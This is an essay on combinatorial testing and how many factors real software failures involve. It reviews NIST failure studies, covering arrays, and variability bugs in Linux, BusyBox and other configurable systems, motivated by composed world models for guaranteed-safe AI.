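# How many components does a composition fault involve? The evidence and what it means for composed world models

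## What is counted when a failure is said to involve several factors

Engineers build most large systems from parts that they have made and checked separately, and they can almost never test every combination of those parts' settings. Combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing, instead tries every pair of settings, or every triple, or every group of some other small size. Whether engineers can rely on a large system because every small group of its parts behaves well depends on how many things have to come together to cause a failure. One can count these, with some care about what to include.

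The question has recently come up in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a proof, where today they mostly supply test results. Such a guarantee needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A verifier can use it to check whether those effects meet a specification of what is acceptable. A single model of everything, accurate down to the laws of physics, would require an immense amount of computation. The paper therefore suggests combining approximate models as modules, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. Experts could check a module once and then reuse it in many world models. The *Safeguarded AI* page of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes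 work on a language for building and maintaining such models.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the usual engineering definitions, in which a failure is a result that differs from the correct one and a fault is the defect in the program that can cause it. A fault may remain in a program for years without causing a failure because the inputs that would reach it never occur. In the guide's example, a faulty line of code is inside two nested conditions and runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300.

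A component here is a separately built part with its own specification, such as a service, a feature module or a model of one physical process. A composition fault appears only when components are combined, even though each meets its own specification. A factor is anything a tester can set. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists configuration options, components and user inputs as things a factor may represent. A component can therefore be a factor, as when a tester chooses between two databases, but many factors are not components.

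The count comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004). A failure's interaction degree is the smallest number of factor settings that must hold together for the failure to occur. NIST calls this the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number. Suppose the control module of a microwave oven fails when the power is High and the time is 20 minutes, but not when only one of those settings holds. This failure has interaction degree 2. Both settings go into one control module, so a failure of degree 2 need not involve two components.

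### Covering arrays

A tester can cover every pair of settings without running every combination. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives an example small enough to check by eye. A program has to run on Windows or Linux, on an Intel or AMD processor, and over IPv4 or IPv6. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair.

| Test | Protocol | Processor | Operating system |
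|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IPv4 | AMD | Linux |
| 2 | IPv4 | Intel | Windows |
| 3 | IPv6 | AMD | Windows |
| 4 | IPv6 | Intel | Linux |

There are twelve pairs of values to cover, four for each choice of two columns. Each test contains three pairs, so the four tests cover each pair exactly once. They leave out half of the triples. No test combines Windows, Intel and IPv6, for example, so the tests would miss a failure that needed exactly those three settings.

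A table of this sort is called a covering array. Each row is a complete test, and for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. This property is called t-way coverage, or pairwise coverage when t = 2.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows why arrays stay small for two-valued factors. Each factor can be written as a column of ons and offs, with one row per test. If the number of tests is even, every column has as many ons as offs, and no two columns are identical or exact opposites, then every pair of values appears for any two factors. If the pair with the first factor on and the second off were missing, for example, the second factor would be on in every row where the first is on. Since both columns contain the same number of ons, they would be identical, which the rule excludes. By the same reasoning,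 a missing on-on pair would make the columns opposites. The three columns of the table above obey the rule, and with four tests no other column can be added without breaking it.

The rule allows 10 columns, one per factor, with six tests, 35 with eight and 126 with ten, and no other arrangement allows more. Twenty tests are enough to cover all pairs among 92,378 two-valued factors. Adding two tests more than triples the number of factors the array can handle, so the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

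Covering larger groups takes more tests, but still far fewer than trying every setting. Kuhn and colleagues (2010) consider a panel of 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. By the rule just described, eight tests cover all pairs of switches. Covering all triples takes 33 tests, and covering all groups of four takes 85.

The standard large example has 20 factors with 10 values each, which gives 10^20 combinations, far more than anyone could run. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) calculate how many tests would cover every combination of values for any four factors. There are C(20,4) = 4,845 ways to choose four factors, and each choice has 10^4 combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 four-factor combinations. Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers one combination for each of the 4,845 choices. If no test repeated a combination from an earlier one, 48,450,000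 / 4,845 = 10,000 tests would be enough. Some repetition is unavoidable, so they allow for two or three times this ideal figure and estimate about 20,000 tests. For pairs, the ideal is 100 tests, and one published tool covers them all in 180.

The ideal number of tests is v^t, where v is the number of values per factor. Multiplying it by the logarithm of the number of factors, k, gives the usual rule of thumb that the number of tests grows roughly as v^t log k. Das and Mészáros (2017), in *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays*, point out that the number of tests is known to grow logarithmically with k when v and t are fixed, but that the correct dependence on v and t is unknown. The known lower bound grows as v^(t−1), and the upper bounds grow roughly as v^t.

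Adding factors requires few extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Adding values per factor, and above all raising the exponent t, requires many more. The NIST guide describes a phone application with nine factors of three to five values each, or 172,800 configurations. Pairwise coverage takes 29 tests, and covering groups of three, four, five and six factors takes 137, 625, 2,532 and 9,168 tests respectively. Each step up multiplies the number of tests by about four.

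In real systems, some combinations cannot exist. If a browser does not run on Linux, the tester cannot just delete the rows that pair the two, because other pairs in those rows would be lost too. Serra and colleagues note that forbidden pairs make finding the smallest array NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In practice, testers use heuristics and accept arrays somewhat larger than necessary.

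### What t-way coverage guarantees

All this would be a curiosity of combinatorics without the following conditional, on which the case for small combinations rests.

> If every failure of a system has interaction degree t or less, and the chosen values and the oracle are adequate, then a test set with t-way coverage triggers every failure.

The oracle is whatever decides whether a test's outcome is right or wrong. "Triggers every failure" means each set of settings sufficient for a failure occurs in at least one test.

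Suppose that three particular settings cause a failure whatever the values of the other factors. An array with 3-way coverage has a row containing those three settings, and that row fails. The array also detects failures of degree 1 or 2, because every single setting or pair is part of some triple. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021), in *Constrained Detecting Arrays*, make the same assumption in their formal model, where a test fails if and only if it contains at least one faulty combination. They add that the array reveals that a faulty combination exists but generally does not identify it. In the 20-factor example, a failed test contains 190 pairs, any of which might be the faulty one. Arrays that can also identify the faulty combination have to be longer. For a small shopping application, 13 tests cover all pairs, while their example of an array that can identify one faulty pair has 24.

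Kuhn and colleagues (2004) call testing under these conditions "effectively exhaustive", meaning it would be as good as trying all 10^20 combinations. But this depends heavily on what counts as "adequate".

If the tester of the microwave tries times of 1, 5 and 60 minutes, the tests will miss the failure at 20 minutes, whatever t is. Most real inputs have far too many values to list, so testers divide the range into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. Kuhn and colleagues (2010) describe a cash machine that should allow withdrawals up to and including $300, but the programmer has written "less than 300". A test with 300 exposes the mistake, but a test with 305 does not. The 2004 paper calls testing that relies on such classes "pseudoexhaustive" rather than exhaustive.

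The oracle is harder, and the NIST guide treats it as the most glaring problem. Even a thousand well-chosen tests are of little help to someone who cannot tell what the correct output should be. The simplest approach is to watch for crashes, but this misses every failure that doesn't cause one. Better oracles check conditions embedded in the code or compute the expected result from a separate mathematical model of the system, but someone has to write those conditions or that model correctly.

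Degree is also a limited measure because it counts settings but not the order in which things happen. A covering array over settings may miss a failure that depends on a long sequence of events, however large t is. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) acknowledge this and expect the method to work less well for real-time software.

Given those assumptions, the conditional is nearly a tautology. Its first clause, that every failure has degree t or less, is an empirical claim about the faults people leave in their systems, so no theorem about arrays can support it. Nobody can know the highest degree in a new system in advance. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) propose relying on past failures instead. If a long history of failures in one type of application includes none that needed more than four settings, they suggest testing that type up to groups of five. NIST's own counts, in which no failure has needed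 more than six, are an attempt to start such a record.

### Features and presence conditions

A second line of research counts features. A product line is a family of programs that developers build from shared code by switching features on or off, and a configuration is one complete set of these choices. Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, study bugs that occur in some configurations but not others. They describe each bug by its presence condition, the logical formula over features that is true in exactly the configurations where the bug occurs.

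Their introductory example is a toy program with two features. A variable x starts at 1. The feature INCR adds 1 to x, and the feature DECR subtracts 1. The program then divides 2 by x. With both features on or both off, x is 1, and with only INCR on, x is 2. With only DECR on, x is 0 and the program crashes. The presence condition is "DECR and not INCR", and the interaction degree is 2. A tester who switched everything on, as Linux developers often do, would miss the crash.

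Whether this is a composition fault depends on the specification of the function that divides. If the function should accept any whole number, the function itself is defective, a test of it alone with zero as input would find the defect, and the repair is to make it handle zero. If callers must never pass it zero, the function meets its specification, each feature does its job correctly, and the fault lies in how the parts are combined. For this second case, Abal and colleagues show that the program can be repaired by subtracting only when INCR is also on, or by making DECR depend on INCR, which forbids the configuration. The crash and the degree are the same in both cases, so a count of settings cannot by itself distinguish a composition fault from an ordinary defect in one part.

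The two lines of research count factors differently, which affects any comparison between them. Abal and colleagues define the "variability degree" of a bug as the number of features named in its presence condition. This number can be higher than the interaction degree but never lower. For example, they report a memory leak in Linux that needs the feature NUMA together with any one of three others (multiprocessor support or either of two debugging options). They record a variability degree of 4 because the condition names four features. But NUMA and one of the other three are enough to cause the leak, so its interaction degree is 2, and a test set with pairwise coverage of the features would trigger it.

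## The case that failures involve few factors: the NIST studies

Pairwise testing had been popular for years before anyone counted how many factors it takes to cause real failures. A group at NIST began counting in the late 1990s. In every collection of real failures they have examined since, from recalled medical devices to web browsers, most failures took only one or two factors to trigger, and none took more than six. They suggest this is because of how programmers write conditions. In one large experiment where they already knew the results of exhaustive testing, tests covering every combination of four factors found all the same failures.

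NIST calls this generalisation the interaction rule. The usual wording, from Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, is that one or two factors trigger most failures, progressively fewer failures need three, four or more, and the maximum degree is small. The rule doesn't specify how small, and six is only the highest degree that anyone in the group has seen. In later talks, Kuhn also uses the name for the conditional about t-way coverage explained above, which is a different kind of claim.

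### Counting conditions in failure reports

The first count of the conditions involved in a failure comes from Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*. They reviewed the US Food and Drug Administration's recall records for 1983 to 1997 to learn what kinds of software mistakes lead manufacturers to recall devices such as insulin pumps, pacemakers and ultrasound scanners. They found 383 software recalls and could identify the type of fault in 342. They then asked what level of testing would have caught each fault before release. Most records had too little detail to answer this, and many gave the cause only as "software error", but 109 described the fault in enough detail for Wallace and Kuhn to count the conditions.

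A single condition, the use of old electrodes, made one device display an error message instead of an equipment alert. A ventilator could fail when two conditions held together: its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions, so tests of all pairs of settings would have exposed the other 106, or 97 percent. The most complex failure, in a drug pump, needed four: the pump had delivered a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged. Only the battery condition looks like an ordinary setting; the other three describe the pump's history, and a tester would have to think of them as factors before any covering array could include them.

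Medical devices mostly run small programs, and failures in larger ones might involve more conditions. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) used the public bug databases of two larger open-source projects, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. For all 194 browser bugs with the status "Verified, Fixed, Critical" and 171 server bugs, they read the description and the instructions for reproducing the bug, then counted the conditions needed to trigger it. A blank "subscribe" window, for example, counted as one condition because opening the window was enough to see the problem.

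These bugs needed more conditions than the medical ones. Two or fewer conditions account for 76 percent of the browser bugs and 70 percent of the server bugs, and three or fewer account for 95 and 89 percent. The maximum was six in both projects. By the published percentages, only one browser bug and no more than about six server bugs needed that many. Even those counts of six may be too high, because server reports often listed the user's configuration settings, of which perhaps only one or two mattered, and Kuhn and Reilly could not always tell which. Their method could also undercount, because they recorded one condition when a report blamed a single function, even though that function might itself set several others.

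In the third study, published in 2004, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large distributed system that gathers and stores scientific data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. One condition was enough to trigger about two thirds of the failures, and none needed more than four.

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a web page that collects the results, adds two more data sets. One comes from K. Z. Bell's 2006 dissertation and covers network security software. A single condition was enough to trigger 17 percent of those failures, the lowest share in any set, but none needed more than five conditions.

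The other set comes from an experiment in which Kuhn and Okun (*Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*) tested a module of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Researchers at Siemens had earlier made 41 faulty versions of the module. According to a 2008 article by Kuhn and colleagues, two thirds of these contained a single change, such as ">" in place of ">=" or a missing condition. The module has 12 inputs, which allow 460,800 combinations of the chosen values. Covering all combinations of values for up to six inputs took 17,000 tests, and a formal model of the module supplied the expected outputs. Tests covering all pairs of input values exposed 53 percent of the faults, and exposing all the faults required tests covering combinations of five.

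The TCAS result is weaker evidence because researchers planted the faults, rather than studying ones that programmers had made by accident. Its advantage is that nobody had to interpret bug reports. However, its percentages measure how many faults the tests detected, not how many factors each fault involved. An array that covers all groups of five factors also contains many groups of six and seven, so it can expose a failure that involves more than five factors by chance.

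The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures at each degree, except for TCAS, where it gives the percentage of faults exposed by tests covering groups of that size.

| Conditions, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA data system | Network security | TCAS (seeded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 28.6 | 41.7 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 | 97 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
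| 3 | 99 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 | 100 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One or two conditions account for most of the failures in every column. That does not justify testing only pairs, and NIST has never claimed it does. In the 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs, or more, which they consider too many for mission-critical software.

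The rule's phrase "progressively fewer" fits the data only from degree two or three upwards, and then only roughly. Among the browser bugs, 47.5 percent involved two conditions and 28.6 percent involved one. In the network data, the figures were 45 percent and 17 percent. None of the server bugs had degree five, but 3.6 percent had degree six.

In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues wrote that the distribution appeared to follow a power law, but that they would need many more data sets to say so in general. This matters to anyone who wants to stop at six, because power laws have long tails. In a power law, each doubling of the degree divides the number of failures by the same factor. In the NASA figures, the share falls from 68 to 25 percent between degrees one and two, a factor of about 3, but from 25 to 2 percent between degrees two and four, a factor of about 12. The tail therefore looks thinner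 than a power law's, which favours the NIST position, although the 2 percent figure rests on only a handful of reports.

### Has anyone at NIST seen a seventh factor?

*Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) adds curves for a second set of Apache bugs, two sets from the MySQL database, and two more labelled DSCS and NeoKylin. All the curves reach 100 percent by degree six. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) presents the same sets and again reports no failure involving more than six variables.

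The largest set, in the 2010 guide, contains 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database. These are flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. One condition was enough to trigger 93 percent of them, and none needed more than three. Kuhn and colleagues report these figures separately because this set covers a single kind of failure, while the others cover any failure that occurred in a given program.

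*How do bugs surface?* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2016) classified 666 bug reports from two applications by the conditions that expose the bug, including the workload and the environment in which the program runs. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) found that "Mandelbugs" involve more factors on average than "Bohrbugs". Bohrbugs depend only on direct factors and are often easy to reproduce. Mandelbugs depend on at least one indirect factor, such as the timing of events or the state of the operating system, and are much harder to reproduce.

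Ratliff and colleagues still conclude that combinatorial testing can find Mandelbugs with high assurance, as long as the indirect factors are present during testing. This condition limits the conclusion considerably. If a failure needs a busy network and the test laboratory has a quiet one, no row of any array will trigger it, however large t is.

In its current answers to common questions, NIST says it has not seen a failure involving more than six factors, and infers that failures of degree seven or higher "appear to be extremely rare". On another page, NIST puts the record at "thousands of failure reports". The medical, browser, server and NASA sets total 803 reports. The denial-of-service set is almost four times as large as those four combined, and the great majority of its failures needed only one condition.

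Even if the 803 reports were a random sample of all failures, which is a generous assumption, finding none of degree seven or more would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.4 percent, or one failure in 270. "Extremely rare" is a reasonable summary for someone who tests shopping websites, but it is less adequate for someone who needs to rule out that one failure.

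The newest statement of the rule, in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (last updated in June 2024), is that "all or nearly all" failures involve one to six factors. This is slightly less strongly worded than the older statements.

### Why failures might need few factors

Without an explanation, the counts would be hard to extend to software that nobody has examined. NIST explains them by how programmers structure code. Kuhn writes out how the ventilator fault might look in code, with the faulty line inside two nested conditions, as in the pressure-and-volume example above. One condition checks the altitude adjustment and the other checks the volume. For a failure to need seven factors in this way, the faulty line would have to be inside conditions on seven variables, and programmers seldom write code like that.

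To check this, Kuhn and colleagues used data from an earlier report on avionics software, which covered five airborne systems in two aircraft models. They counted the variables in all 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements. Of these, 5,691 had one variable, 1,509 had two and 344 had three. Only 19 expressions had seven or more, and one of them had 19 variables. Expressions with at most one, two, three and four variables made up 74, 94, 98 and 99 percent of the total. In the NASA data system, failures involving at most one, two, three and four factors made up 68, 93, 98 and 100 percent.

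The match is striking, but the number of variables in a branch is not quite the same as the degree of a failure. The branch counts cover each expression separately and ignore nesting, which makes them too low as a guide to failures. In the ventilator example, the two checks would enter the table as two branches with one variable each, yet the failure has degree 2. The counts can also be too high. An expression that is true when any one of seven variables is set counts as seven variables, but setting one of them is enough to enter the branch.

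A bigger difficulty is that factors can combine to cause a failure without appearing together in any condition. In the toy program with INCR and DECR, the crash occurs at a division that doesn't refer to either feature. A similar program could have seven features that each add 1 to a counter that can hold at most 6. Each branch would depend on only one feature, but the failure would have degree 7. NIST's talks list "value propagation issues" among the exceptions to the rule, which seems to be the same point. The explanation works for faults behind a guard, which are probably very common, but it accounts for few of the faults that build up in the data.

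Most of the other data sets have curves lower than the one for branches, meaning that their failures needed more factors than a typical branch contains. NIST attributes this to testing and use, which remove the easy failures first. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose each factor has ten equally likely values and testers choose inputs at random. A given single setting occurs in one test out of 10, a given pair in one out of 100, and a given triple in one out of 1,000. After 1,000 tests, a failure of degree 1 has almost no chance of having escaped detection, and a failure of degree 2 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The chance is 37 percent for degree 3 and 90 percent for degree 4.

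*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) develops this into a model with two assumptions, one about how branch conditions are distributed in code and one about the proportion of t-way combinations that testing has reached. The model closely reproduces the observed distributions. For each degree taken separately, it reduces to the standard reliability model, in which the number of remaining faults declines exponentially as testing continues. The model supports the rule, but it also implies that a high-degree failure can stay in a program for a very long time before anyone encounters and reports it.

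### Fielded products and products in development

Pairs accounted for 97 percent of failures in the medical devices, which were fielded products, compared with 93 percent in the NASA system and less in the browser and server, all three of which were then in development. This surprised Kuhn and colleagues in 2004. They had expected fielded products to fail in more complicated ways, since testing should remove the easy failures first. They connect this expectation with the "Heisenbug" hypothesis that the bugs left in fielded systems tend to be transient and hard to reproduce.

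They also cite two famous failures of degree 1, each triggered by a single factor. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity, which was higher than Ariane 4's, made a numerical conversion fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that brought down the network and disabled the ship. Their counterexample is the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed after a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes.

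NIST's 2010 guide gives a different explanation, proposing that testing and use do push the curve towards failures that need more conditions, and that the NASA failures look simple because they came from the development phase. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn gives rough numbers of users for each data set, and the share of failures that needed only one condition generally falls as those numbers rise. The share was 68 percent for the NASA system, which had tens of testers; 66 percent for the medical applications, which had hundreds of users; 29 percent for the browser and 42 percent for the server, which had tens of millions; and 17 percent for the network protocols, which had hundreds of millions.

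This pattern would reconcile the two accounts, since a released medical device may have had far less use than a test version of a popular browser. But it rests on five data points, from programs that differ in size and purpose. The labels are also inconsistent. The guide's text treats every set except NASA's as fielded software, while its own table lists the browser and the server as being in development or beta release. If the pattern is real, the failures left in a mature, heavily used system would need more factors than those already on record for it, so a tester who chose t from that record would set it too low. Testing one degree higher than the history requires, as the 2004 paper suggests, would help a little.

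### What NIST claims and what it disclaims

The best direct evidence for relying on small combinations comes from a test suite rather than from bug reports. The Document Object Model (DOM) is a standard for representing and interacting with the objects in a web browser. NIST had written 36,626 conformance tests for DOM events, such as mouse clicks and key presses, which covered every combination of the chosen values. Kuhn reports the results of replacing these tests with covering arrays.

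| Groups covered | Tests | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,818 | 72 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 72 |
| 6 | 4,227 | 72 |

4-way coverage found all 72 failures that the exhaustive tests had found, using under 5 percent of the tests. Pairwise testing would have missed 45 of them. A tester who moved from pairs to triples would have seen no new failures and might well have wrongly concluded that none were left. Kuhn's slides list a pass or a fail for only 509 of the 1,818 four-way tests and do not explain the rest, which leaves some doubt about the details. The experiment also covers only one standard, and it was exhaustive only over the values that NIST had chosen.

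Combinatorial testing can help engineers a lot even when nobody knows the full set of failures. Kuhn describes a trial in which graduate students at the University of Texas at Dallas retested four packages of a subway control system. The company's 438 tests had found 7 bugs. The students' 296 combinatorial tests found 22, though they missed one of the original 7.

NIST concludes that testing every group of four to six factors gives very strong assurance. It calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but immediately adds "within reason!", and on the same page it acknowledges that the testing is not guaranteed to find all defects. The main exceptions listed in the talks are value propagation, the division of inputs into classes, timing, and "more complex interactions". By including the last of these, NIST in effect admits that the rule that failures involve few factors may not always hold.

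The division into classes was a problem from the start. Kuhn and Reilly required two things for the method to give high assurance: failures must have a low degree, and testers must be able to list the relevant conditions from the specification. They thought both of their projects clearly met the first requirement, but called the second "more problematic". The same condition often appeared in several of the server's bug reports, while almost every condition in the browser's reports was unique to one report. A tester could have covered every pair of factors on a sensible list and still have missed a browser bug of degree 2, because the list left out one of its two conditions.

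NIST offers a partial check on the tester's list of values. For any branch in the program, let B be the share of t-way combinations of values that lead into it. A branch that needs two on-off inputs to be on, for example, has B = 1/4 among pairs. Let M be the share of t-way combinations that the tests cover. If M + B is greater than 1, the uncovered combinations are too few to include all those that lead into the branch, so at least one test must enter it. A covering array has M = 1, and B is above zero for any branch that t of the chosen values can reach. So if a branch remains unvisited after a t-way test set has run, something is wrong with the tester's list, and NIST advises changing the input values or raising t. The check can reveal a missing value only when the program has a branch for it, not when the programmer forgot to write that branch.

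Of these exceptions, NIST has worked most directly on order and timing. Ordinary covering arrays ignore order, so the group has developed sequence covering arrays, in which each test is an ordering of events. For example, six devices can be connected in 720 orders, but 10 tests are enough to cover every possible order of any three devices, with other connections allowed in between. Covering both orders of any two devices takes only two tests, one with all six devices in any order and one with that order reversed.

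This deals with failures such as "the system crashes if A starts before B is connected", but not with events that recur thousands of times or failures that depend on the exact interval between two events. For real-time software, Kuhn and Reilly suggested using combinatorial tests on subsystems.

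## The case that small sets of features suffice: product lines and telephone services

Most of the factors in NIST's counts are inputs or states, such as a ventilator's air flow or a pump's battery charge. Features are closer to components, because programmers often write them as separate pieces of code, different people maintain them, and users combine them in ways no developer has tried. If failures among features also require only two or three features, that is more direct evidence about composition than NIST's counts.

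### Ninety-eight bugs in four systems

Abal and colleagues, whose toy program with INCR and DECR appeared earlier, assembled the best-documented collection of such bugs. It has 43 bugs from the Linux kernel, 23 from the Apache web server, 18 from BusyBox (a package of small Unix tools) and 14 from Marlin, the software inside many 3D printers. BusyBox has 551 features and Linux has 16,490. The researchers searched the projects' histories for fixes whose descriptions or code mentioned features, and read the promising ones. For each bug, they worked out by hand which features had to be on or off, traced the execution to the error, and wrote a small stand-alone program with the same bug.

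Of the 98 bugs, 41 have one feature in their presence condition, 35 have two, 17 have three, one has four, and four have five. So 57 are interaction bugs, and 22 of those involve three or more features. Those 22 count against the claim that testing pairs is enough.

The method of counting is part of the explanation, because a condition can name more features than are needed to cause the bug, as with the NUMA memory leak. The study lists the form of every condition, so one can instead count the settings needed to cause each bug. This lowers the number of bugs with interaction degree three or more from 22 to 15.

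| Features | Bugs by features named | Bugs by settings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 35 | 42 |
| 3 | 17 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

The remaining 15 are real. One three-feature bug was in BusyBox's small web server. Its condition involves the features for compressing replies, for password protection, and for processors with a memory management unit. If a browser announced that it accepted gzip-compressed replies and the server had to return an error message, the server sent the message uncompressed but labelled it as gzip. A browser that trusted the label would then try to decompress plain text. Sending an uncompressed error message is fine, and so is labelling a compressed page as gzip, but the server combined the uncompressed message with the gzip label.

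A five-feature bug affected Linux on 32-bit PowerPC processors. The feature KPROBES lets developers insert probes into a running kernel for debugging by overwriting the kernel's instructions in memory. The kernel can also write-protect that memory, and on these processors it failed to lift the protection when KPROBES was on. Only these two mechanisms conflict. The other settings in the condition seem mostly to identify the machines on which both are present.

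At least some of the 98 bugs look like composition faults in the strict sense. Developers fixed 38 of the 98 partly or wholly outside the ordinary code, by changing which code a feature enables or which features can be combined. Thirty of the Linux bugs involve a feature from a different subsystem than the one where the error occurs, and most Linux developers work on a single subsystem.

Abal and colleagues ask readers not to draw statistical conclusions from their counts, which they print in grey as a reminder. They looked for a variety of bugs and did not sample at random. Their collection therefore shows that bugs needing three or five features occur in mature, widely used software, but it doesn't show how common they are.

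### What pairwise tests catch by luck

Pairwise testing does not guarantee catching every bug in this sample. Assuming an adequate oracle, a pairwise test set is certain to trigger 83 of the 98 bugs. Covering triples raises that to 94, covering groups of four adds nothing, and covering groups of five catches all 98.

But pairwise tests also contain many combinations of three or more settings. For a system with BusyBox's 551 features, 14 tests are enough to cover all pairs, ignoring constraints between features. Suppose that within those tests the settings of any few features combine roughly at random. A particular combination of three settings then has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in each test, and about an 85 percent chance (1 − (7/8)^14) of appearing at least once. For five settings, the chance of appearing at least once is about 36 percent (1 − (31/32)^14). One would expect the tests to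 trigger about nine of the 11 three-setting bugs and one or two of the four five-setting bugs, bringing the total to about 94 of the 98 bugs.

This calculation is rough, and constraints can make it wrong, as the Linux case below shows, but it explains how a method that guarantees so little can do well in practice. A developer who wants to remove most bugs would be pleased with 94, but someone who needs to know that no bug remains can rely only on the 83.

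### Switching off one feature at a time

Testing with as many features on as possible would expose 49 of the 98 bugs. Of the other 49, 45 require exactly one particular feature to be off, and some of these also require other features to be on.

This pattern arises because one feature's code often does work that another feature depends on. In one Linux bug, the driver for the TWL4030 chip passes on a pointer that only the OF_IRQ feature's code sets. When the driver is enabled and OF_IRQ is disabled, the kernel follows a null pointer and crashes.

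The larger collection grew from *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, in which Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski proposed a test strategy based on the pattern. The tester starts with every feature on, then makes one configuration for each feature, with only that feature off. This needs at most as many configurations as there are features and would find 94 of the 98 bugs.

The strategy was tailored to Linux, so it is unsurprising that it would have found 40 of the original 42 bugs there. The 55 bugs later collected from the other three projects are a better test, and the strategy would have found 53 of them.

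Whether the method catches a bug depends on how many features must be off to trigger it, and hardly at all on the bug's degree. For any t features in a larger system, the method tests the combination with all t on and the t combinations with exactly one off. These are t + 1 of the 2^t possible combinations, which is three of the four for a pair but only six of the 32 for a group of five. Yet the method finds two of the four five-feature bugs, because one needs all five features on and another needs four on and one off. The four bugs it misses all need at least two features off. One of them has degree only 2, so pairwise testing is certain to catch it.

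Switching off one feature at a time would require up to 551 configurations for BusyBox and up to 16,490 for Linux. Covering every pair of features would require 14 and 18 respectively, if dependencies between features are ignored. The advantage of switching off one feature at a time is that the configurations are easy to construct even when thousands of features depend on one another.

### Ten sampling methods compared

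In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) compared covering pairs of features with covering larger groups and with the simpler strategies. They gathered 135 known faults from 24 open-source programs written in C, 30 of them from the Linux collection just described. For each method and fault, they checked whether the method selects a configuration in which the fault occurs, without running any tests. This assumes a perfect oracle.

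Of the 135 faults, 75 depend on one option and 38 on two, together making up 84 percent. Another 12 depend on three options, 4 on four, 3 on five, 2 on six, and 1 on seven.

That last fault occurs only when seven particular options are all off, one more option than in any fault NIST has reported. The two six-option faults also need at least four of their options off. The seven-option fault needs no nested conditions, so NIST's explanation for the low counts, that programmers rarely nest seven conditions, doesn't apply to it. A programmer can write a single line that uses "or" to include a piece of code if any of seven options is on. If the programmer forgets the case in which none is on, the result can be a failure of degree 7.

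Medeiros and colleagues first tested the methods under simplified conditions, treating each source file separately and ignoring constraints between options. Every method that covers groups of a fixed size, from pairs upwards, found more than 92 percent of the faults. Since 22 of the faults depend on three or more options, pairwise sampling must have found at least 12 of those, even though it doesn't guarantee finding them. This agrees with the rough calculation above. Methods that cover groups of five or six options found every fault, including the one that depends on seven options. Switching off one option at a time found fewer, between 78 and 80 percent.

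Two results make pairwise coverage somewhat less impressive. Random selection found 124 faults on average, or 92 percent, with only 2.6 configurations per file. Combining pairs with one-option-off found 131 faults with 3.5 configurations per file, so each strategy finds some faults that the other misses.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with the 47 faults from Linux and BusyBox, adding one complication at a time. One was the build system, which determines which files are compiled. In Linux, 97 percent of source files are compiled only in certain configurations. Triggering a fault in such a file also requires the options that include the file. When these options were counted, the share of faults that needed only one option fell from 40 to 17 percent, although the faults were the same. The results in the table include build information.

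| Size of groups covered | Faults found, of 47 | Configurations per file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 42 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 45 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 47 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 47 | 12 |

Testing pairs of options found 70 percent of these faults. Testing triples found nine more faults than pairs and needed about one extra configuration per file, which seems worthwhile. One-option-off found 39 faults with 2.3 configurations per file, so here it found more faults than pairs with fewer configurations. Without the build information, pairs and one-option-off had each found 39.

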